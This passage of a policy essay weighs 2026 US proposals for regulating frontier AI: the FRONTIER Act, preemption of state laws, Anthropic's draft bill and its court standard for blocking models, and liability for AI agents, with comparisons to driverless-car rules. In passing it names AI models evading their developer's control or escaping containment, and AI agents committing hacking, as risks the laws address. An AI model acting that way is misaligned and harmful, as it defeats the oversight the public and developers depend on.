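In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and compulsory reports of serious incidents. Obernolte says it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The reports would also begin to provide the count of incidents that frontier AI lacks. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override of state laws a "generational mistake" because states have acted while Congress stalled. Congress has been trying to pass a driverless car law since 2017. Twenty-four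 state attorneys general had already opposed an earlier federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

Most ordinary injury suits would probably survive the June draft because they don't rest on a law that specifically regulates AI development. A defendant could still argue that a claim about how it trained a model amounts to regulating development. Carmakers and device makers litigated similar questions up to the Supreme Court, and carmakers waited years for the answer in *Geier*. A badly worded override could therefore create new legal uncertainty even as it removed the existing uncertainty.

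Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

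To block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm from blocking the model, but doesn't mention the harm from leaving it available. Evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could limit suits like Florida's, where the state has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

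One reasonable argument for the draft is that an agency that can block any model can also punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious" executive branch. He also thinks the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some things the company wants. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it.

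The record of driverless cars supports the critics on the power to block. California barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of the November incidents, without first needing a judge's approval. If officials had needed to prove an imminent catastrophe in court, the cars would have stayed on the road for months. But an agency with that power and no deadline may never reach a decision, as happened with General Motors' shuttle. Letting an agency act quickly, with a court reviewing its decision soon afterwards, would address much of both concerns.

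Other proposals would increase liability. Senate negotiators have discussed a federal duty of care for AI firms, along with a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trahan has separately proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Holding both liable could give operators a reason to supervise their agents, but it could also let developers shift the blame onto operators, as happened to the test driver in Uber's Arizona crash.

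Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January, but Trump can veto their bills. A developer training a model for release in 2027 will probably have to finish it before knowing which of these rules, if any, will apply.
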